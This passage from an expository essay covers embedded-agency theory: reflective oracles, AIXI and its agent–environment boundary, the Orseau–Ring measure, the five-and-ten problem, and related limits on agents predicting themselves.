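The contrarian shows why the random answers matter. The correct chance of a yes is 1 when *x* is below ½ and 0 when *x* is above ½. A graph of the correct chance against *x* therefore drops from 1 to 0 at *x* = ½ without touching the diagonal line on which the two are equal. But at exactly ½ the rule allows every chance from 0 to 1, which adds a vertical line joining the two levels and crossing the diagonal at ½. The mathematician Shizuo Kakutani proved that a fixed point exists for any finite list of numbers between 0 and 1 if the permitted corrections form an unbroken range in this way and their graph is closed. There are infinitely many programs and thresholds, so Fallenstein and colleagues use an extension of his theorem to infinite lists.

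The oracle treats a program that may run forever as if it always stopped, and assigns the missing probability to output 0, to output 1 or partly to each. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle assigns output 1 a probability between 0.3 and 0.5 and bases all its answers about the program on that value.

A reflective oracle gives the correct probability of the contrarian's output, but anyone who bets on a single output will lose half the time, so the contrarian remains unpredictable in Scriven's sense. The oracle also lets programs reason about one another without an endless regress, and agents that use it to choose their actions play the equilibria of game theory.

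### The cost of consistency

No computer can serve as a reflective oracle. Suppose a computer could calculate, to within 0.1, the oracle's chance of saying yes to any question. Then one could write a program *D* that calculates this chance for the question "is the probability that *D* outputs 1 greater than ½?" and outputs 0 if the result is above ½ and 1 otherwise. *D* uses no random numbers and does not consult the oracle, so its probability of outputting 1 is either 0 or 1, and the rule does not allow the oracle to answer at random. If *D* outputs 0, the oracle must always say no, but then the calculated chance would have been at most 0.1 and *D* would have output 1. If *D* outputs 1, the oracle must always say yes, but then the calculated chance would have been at least 0.9 and *D* would have output 0. Both cases are contradictory, so no computer can calculate the oracle's chances this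 accurately for every question.

A quantity is *limit-computable*, a weaker property than being computable, if a computer can produce an endless series of guesses that converges to the right value, even if nobody can say in general how close any particular guess is. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and Wyeth and colleagues extend this to programs with more than two possible outputs. A version of *D* that contradicts the thousandth guess doesn't prevent convergence, because later guesses can take into account what it did. But someone who needs a forecast by a deadline has to use a guess of unknown accuracy.

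Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses such an oracle to build a predictor that can consider hypotheses about its own forecasts. *Solomonoff induction* is an idealised method for predicting a sequence of digits. It considers every hypothesis that a program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The standard predictor is harder to compute than the computable hypotheses it considers. Giving the hypotheses access to an ordinary oracle makes them stronger, but the predictor then needs a still stronger oracle. With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to the same class as its hypotheses.

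Kusum proves that any hypothesis computable from the predictor's forecasts is also in this class, and that the hypothesis's total advantage over the predictor has a fixed limit. If that limit is 50 bits, the average advantage over a million digits is at most 0.00005 bits per digit.

One such hypothesis describes a contrary source, which produces a 1 with probability 1 − *p* whenever the predictor gives the next digit a probability *p* of being 1. If the digits come from this source, the predictor's forecasts approach the source's probabilities, so *p* must approach ½. The forecasts are then accurate as probabilities, but a guess at any single digit is still wrong about half the time.

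## Agents that are part of the world they model

Kusum's predictor can represent worlds that respond to its forecasts, but it only forecasts. An agent also acts, and its actions change the world it is trying to predict. An *embedded agent* is made of the same stuff as its environment, is smaller than it, and can be changed by it. The standard theories of ideal agents instead describe an agent that deals with its world from outside, like a person playing a video game. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

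### AIXI and its boundary

At every step, AIXI takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the rule by which it picks its action at step *k*. Split into two lines, the rule is

*W* = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), over all programs *q* for which *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ

*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × *W*

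In the second line, each maximum is over one action and each sum is over the percept that follows it, from step *k* to step *m*. The terms are:

- *a*, *o* and *r* are the actions, observations and rewards, and *m* is the last step for which the agent plans.
- *q* is a program that describes one possible world.
- *U* is a general-purpose computer. It runs *q*, feeds it the agent's actions and prints the percepts that this world would return.
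- ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits. A world with a ten-bit description gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, so simple worlds count for more.
- *W* is the total weight of all the worlds that would return exactly this series of percepts. Worlds that contradict what the agent has already observed drop out.
- The sums and maxima give the expected reward, up to a constant factor, on the assumption that the agent also picks the best action at every later step.
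- "arg max" is the action with the highest total, as opposed to the total itself.

Suppose there are only two possible worlds and the agent plans one step ahead. In the world with a three-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives none. In the world with a five-bit program, the rewards are reversed. The left button scores 1/8 and the right button 1/32, so the agent presses left. If it receives no reward, it rules out the three-bit program and presses right from then on.

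Only actions and percepts cross the boundary between AIXI and its world. The program *q* takes actions as inputs and does not need to model how they are produced. This makes it easy to compare alternatives, because one can run the same program twice with different inputs.

AIXI is also not in any of the worlds it considers. Each of those worlds is a program, and no program can carry out AIXI's rule, which requires weighing infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. For the same reason, none of those worlds contains a second AIXI, so the usual proofs that AIXI learns to predict its world do not apply to a world that does.

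AIXI can represent its own destruction only in a limited way. A program may stop printing percepts, and Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's death in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). If the possible next percepts have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, for example, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of receiving no next percept. In the rule above, a world that stops before step *m* adds nothing to the score of the actions that led there. But AIXI cannot represent damage to itself. Suppose a robot touches a live wire, which burns out half its circuits and makes it choose badly afterwards. No program *q* can describe this, because the rule takes a maximum at every later step, which assumes the agent will keep choosing perfectly.

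### An agent that the environment runs

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), the computer scientists Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring remove the boundary between agent and environment in two steps. First, the agent shares its memory with the environment, which can overwrite it. Then the environment also carries out all of the agent's computations, so the agent's speed and memory depend on the world it lives in. Orseau and Ring call the result the first formal measure of intelligence for agents fully embedded in their environment.

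In simplified form, the measure ranks starting programs up to a given length. To score a program, one places it in every possible world, lets the world run, and adds up the value of what happens, weighted by each world's probability. The best agent is the program with the highest score.

For example, suppose a robot has a two-bit program. It moves right if the first bit is 1 and left if it is 0. After each move, the law of its world copies the second bit into the first. Each move to the right is worth 1 point, and the run lasts three moves.

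| Starting program | Moves | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | left, left, left | 0 |
| 01 | left, right, right | 2 |
| 10 | right, left, left | 1 |
| 11 | right, right, right | 3 |

The best program is 11. If the robot starts with program 10, the world overwrites its first bit, so the robot turns left after its first move. AIXI's rule cannot express this overwriting.

However, the robot no longer makes a separate choice. In AIXI's rule, the action is an input, so asking "what if it had gone right?" means running the same world with a different input. Once the two-bit robot has started, its world takes no more inputs. The only alternatives are the four rows of the table, and someone outside the world chooses among them before the run begins. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory relies on a superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing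 Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, grant that the theory seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can explain much about intelligence. The measure can rank finished agents, but it does not give an agent inside the world a way to decide.

An agent of this kind also has to treat its own future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) show, in a working paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), that simple ways of reasoning about those versions can let an agent put off an important task forever. Suppose a robot has to press a button once, on any day. Each morning it concludes that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button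 never gets pressed.

### Four problem areas

Demski and Garrabrant, who also worked at MIRI, sort the difficulties into four overlapping areas.

*Decision theory* concerns what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the world. It also covers worlds in which others can predict the agent. For example, suppose Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states a probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. If she shows only low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob infers that every hidden card is high and she loses a dollar on each, for an average loss of 50 cents. Showing a low card looks best once she has seen it, but a policy of showing low cards doubles her average loss.

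*Embedded world-models* are models small enough to fit inside an agent that is much smaller than its world. Such an agent usually cannot include the true world among its hypotheses, so its beliefs may never settle. Suppose an agent thinks a coin lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 70 per cent by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. When heads are ten ahead, the agent considers 70 per cent about 4,800 times as likely as 30 per cent. Sooner or later tails will be ten ahead, and the agent will be just as confident in 30 per cent.

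*Robust delegation* concerns an agent that builds a more capable successor or improves itself. The agent has to trust the successor without being able to predict its actions in detail. The successor has to work out the original agent's goals, which that agent may not fully understand.

*Subsystem alignment* concerns parts of an agent that work against the whole. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a subsystem to make money, and that subsystem may then propose profitable plans that do great damage. An agent may also accidentally create a subsystem that works against it when searching many possible programs for one that performs well.

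### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its world as two short programs, each of which can refer to the text of both. The world pays 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

"if I take the five, I get *x*, and if I take the ten, I get *y*".

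If the agent finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the five, even though the bills are worth 5 and 10.

The reason is that logic treats "if A, then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, so the sentence is true whenever A is false. Let *P* be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

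1. Suppose that *P* has a proof that the agent has time to find.
2. The agent then has a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, so it takes the five.
3. It gets 5, which makes the first half of *P* true. It does not take the ten, so the second half is also true.
4. Therefore, if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent's own system of proof can establish this, because it has access to both programs.

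In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if a system with enough arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. So the agent eventually finds a proof of *P* and takes the five.

The statement the agent proved, "If I take the ten, I get 0", is true in the logical sense because the agent does not take the ten. But to choose well, the agent needs to know what it *would* get if it took the ten, and the logical "if" does not express that. Thinking for longer does not help, since a longer search is what leads the agent to the proof.

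Probabilities lead to a similar difficulty. The probability of getting ten dollars given that the agent takes the ten is the probability of both, divided by the probability that it takes the ten. If the agent is certain that it will take the five, this ratio is 0 divided by 0.

Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs:

- The agent could look for the shortest proofs first and act on whichever it finds. In this example it would take the ten, because the honest proof is very short. But in a world that is harder to analyse, the misleading proof may be shorter.
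- The agent could allow for a small chance of a hardware fault. Suppose it always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects a right turn to go badly, but only because it imagines itself damaged.
- The agent could sometimes act at random, without being able to predict when. It would then learn from experience what the other action brings.

Random trials can also mislead an agent. Suppose the agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it or does not think a one-off anomaly deserves punishment. But the interviewer would not hire an agent that steals as a policy, so the trial misleads the agent about the consequences of stealing deliberately.

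People who study the problem see at once that the agent should take the ten, because they look at it from outside. They can try different agent programs in the same world and compare the payoffs. In endophysics terms, they have an external description that leaves the agent's program unspecified. The agent cannot make the same comparison, because it is part of the world and cannot remove itself to try another program in its place.

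### Predicting actions and percepts together

Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct way to put AIXI into its own model of the world. Ordinary AIXI considers programs that print percepts in response to actions. *Joint AIXI* considers programs that print the entire history, including the actions, so its own behaviour becomes evidence about which program is running. Suppose two programs are equally likely at first, and the agent goes left with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. If the agent goes left, the first program becomes nine times as likely as the second.

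However, joint AIXI chooses its actions by maximising reward, which no program in its list can do in general. The history it produces may therefore match none of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter deal with this by assuming the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

They then consider a world in which each percept repeats the last action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never fully learns this rule. However long it runs, its confidence that the percept will repeat the action will again fall short of certainty by at least some fixed amount. Ordinary AIXI's predictor learns the rule for every sequence of actions.

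This failure goes away if the predictor rescales its probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. They can add up to less because some programs stop printing. With rescaling, which turns 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.75 and 0.25, for example, the predictor learns to predict any deterministic world that a computer can simulate, even against an adversary. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether this also holds for worlds that involve chance. They also have not proved that joint AIXI fails when it chooses its own actions, because they do not know whether it would ever choose the harmful ones.

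They think more highly of versions of AIXI that use a reflective oracle, because these agents' hypotheses include their own behaviour. But the agents still need unlimited computing power, and it is unclear how they would handle self-improvement.

### Agents that are uncertain about themselves

Meulemans and colleagues also have the agent predict its actions and percepts together. They call each hypothesis a *universe*, because it describes the agent and everything the agent deals with. They prove that if the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if other agents in the universe keep learning and changing.

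The condition is hard to meet when agents model one another. Suppose Ann adds Bob's strategy to her list of hypotheses. This changes her predictions and her best strategy, which may no longer be on Bob's list. If Bob adds it, his own strategy changes, and Ann has to start again. A list is a fixed point of this process if it already contains the strategies of the agents who use it. Meulemans and colleagues obtain such lists either with reflective oracles or with their own predictor, the *reflective universal inductor*.

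Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about others' choices. Suppose it plays a single game against a copy of itself. If both cooperate, each scores 3, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. If the agent considers the copy's choice independent of its own, it defects, because defecting scores more whatever the copy does. Let *s* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent. Cooperating then scores 3*s* on average, and defecting scores *s* + 5(1 − *s*). Cooperating has the higher average if *s* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent, and for an exact copy *s* is 1.

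This calculation follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. *Causal decision theory* counts only an action's effects and recommends defection, because cooperating does not cause the copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the causal theory suits an agent that intervenes from outside, while an embedded agent should use all the evidence its choice provides. Their convergence theorem does not settle this dispute, since agents following either theory can use the same accurate predictions.

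They also show that a preference for simple hypotheses leads an agent to expect others like itself. Two unrelated programs of 1,000 bits each take about 2,000 bits to describe, but two copies of one program might take only 1,020. A universe with the copies then gets about 2⁹⁸⁰ times as much weight as one with the unrelated programs. They prove that some link between agent and environment remains whichever computer one uses to measure program length.

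An agent can predict well and still choose badly. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 at every step and is 99 per cent sure that any departure from its routine would bring nothing forever. In fact, another action would bring 1 at every step. The agent estimates that this action is worth at most 0.01, so it never tries it. Its predictions about its actual life all come true, and nothing corrects its mistake. Such beliefs can be worse for an embedded agent, because it may take its own departure from routine as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead may never reach the best strategy, even as judged by their own beliefs.

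This resembles the five-and-ten problem, in which the agent also expects a poor result from an action it never takes. In both cases, the agent lacks reliable information about the alternatives, and convergence applies only to the history that actually happens.

No computer can run the theory's agents exactly, and all of them must consult the same oracle, which provides what Meulemans and colleagues call "precomputed consistency". Meulemans and colleagues also leave out the possibility that the agent or its environment changes the agent's program. The agents are embedded in the sense that they model themselves as part of the world, but the theory still does not cover the live wire that defeats AIXI's rule.

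### Testing and measuring oneself

Gonda and colleagues use Ismael's distinction between observational and agentive perspectives to define the scope of their particle model. They study how an observer acquires information, not how it acts. Most of the other limits on internal observers also concern observation. These limits apply to an agent only if the way it gathers and stores information meets their premises.

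Computational complementarity arises only when a test destroys information and the experimenter can neither copy the machine nor undo the test. A program can often avoid this. For example, reading a book about a chess position changes a chess program's memory, but the program can save a copy first and test how both versions play the position. A person cannot do this, and a robot can restore its software but not a worn wheel or an empty battery. Complementarity therefore restricts embedded agents only in the respects that they cannot copy or restore. Applying it to agents is an inference, since Moore's experimenter was separate from the machine.

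A coarse self-model does not necessarily help. In the three-state machine, "did it start in state 1?" and "did it start in state 2?" are both coarse questions, but no single test always answers both. A coarse question causes no problem if one test can reveal everything the agent needs to know.

Breuer's theorem on self-measurement applies to an agent that is part of a larger system if two different states of that system leave the agent in the same state. Almost every embedded agent meets this condition. If someone moves a box behind a wall, a robot on the other side stays in the same state, so no record in the robot can distinguish all the present states of the world that contains it. Demski and Garrabrant reach a similar conclusion from the agent's size, because a complete model of the world would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself. The connection with Breuer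 is an inference.

In this case a coarse self-model avoids the limit, because the theorem excludes only a complete description. Suppose a robot records that its battery is more than half full, and writing the record uses 0.001 per cent of the battery's capacity. The record is right unless the charge was between 50 and 50.001 per cent, and the robot can avoid that error by recording "more than half" only when the charge is above 51 per cent.

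The agents of Meulemans and colleagues are also consistent with Breuer's result, because they learn to predict their own actions and percepts, not the complete state of the universe. An agent never has to distinguish between two universes that would always give it the same history.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent might know the true physics and the starting conditions but lack the computing power to work out more than a rough version of what follows. Better measurements would not resolve the resulting uncertainty.

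### Predicting and learning from inside

Wolpert applies his theorems to embedded agents, starting from the fact that information about the universe typically belongs to an agent inside it. An agent meets the theorems' premises if it can consider a question and give a yes-or-no answer, as a robot can by pressing one of two buttons. AIXI's formal rule does not meet them, because AIXI is not part of the histories it considers.

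The robot then cannot guarantee correct answers to every question, and two robots with independently adjustable setups cannot both be infallible about each other. A coarse self-model does not help, because "will your answer be no?" concerns a single bit, which is as coarse as a question can be. The robot can avoid this problem only by changing the task, for example by answering after the event or giving a probability.

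The theories based on reflective oracles take the second option. This fits Wolpert's theorems, which rule out guaranteed answers but not accurate probabilities, though this compatibility is again an inference.

The epistemic horizons of the particle world depend on two more specific premises, a linear law and an observer that starts with limited information about its measuring instruments. A program can copy a bit into blank memory without disturbing the original, so the half-knowledge limit does not apply to agents in a digital world such as the three cells. An ordinary robot does not closely meet the premises either, because it usually knows the starting state of its instruments far more precisely than its task requires. It can therefore catch a ball using a rough estimate of both position and momentum.

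Part of the result applies under any reversible law. An embedded agent needs some memory in a known state, such as blank memory, before it can learn anything about an object's present or future. A coarse self-model does not remove this requirement, although an agent that records less needs less blank memory. Gonda and colleagues make the general argument for observers, and it extends easily to agents, because an agent must observe before it can act on what it has learned.

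### Acting from inside

These limits matter less for acting than they seem to. On Ismael's account, a decision helps to make itself true, so an agent does not have to predict its choice before making it. Meulemans and colleagues similarly describe agents whose actions may be fixed by the actual universe. Such an agent does not know which universe it is in or which strategy it is following, so as far as it can tell, several actions remain possible.

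Ismael's distinction also suggests that the agent in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong by treating its own action as a fact to derive from its program, as an observer would, and then using a proof that depends on this fact to decide what to do. This diagnosis is an inference, and Demski and Garrabrant do not regard the problem as solved. They note that the choice seems easy for people who separate themselves from the world and think only about external consequences, such as how much each bill is worth.

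An agent could imitate this with a deliberately coarse self-model that describes the two bills and what they buy but leaves its own decision unspecified. Because the model would not include the agent's program, the agent could not prove that it will take the five, so the misleading proof would never arise. The agent would compare 5 with 10 and take the ten.

An agent whose model leaves out how it decides would also do badly in the game against its copy. The model would omit the reason the copy will decide the same way, so the agent would defect. To see the connection, the agent has to include its own way of deciding in the model while remaining uncertain about the result. How much of itself an agent should include therefore depends on whether anything else in its world reasons as it does.
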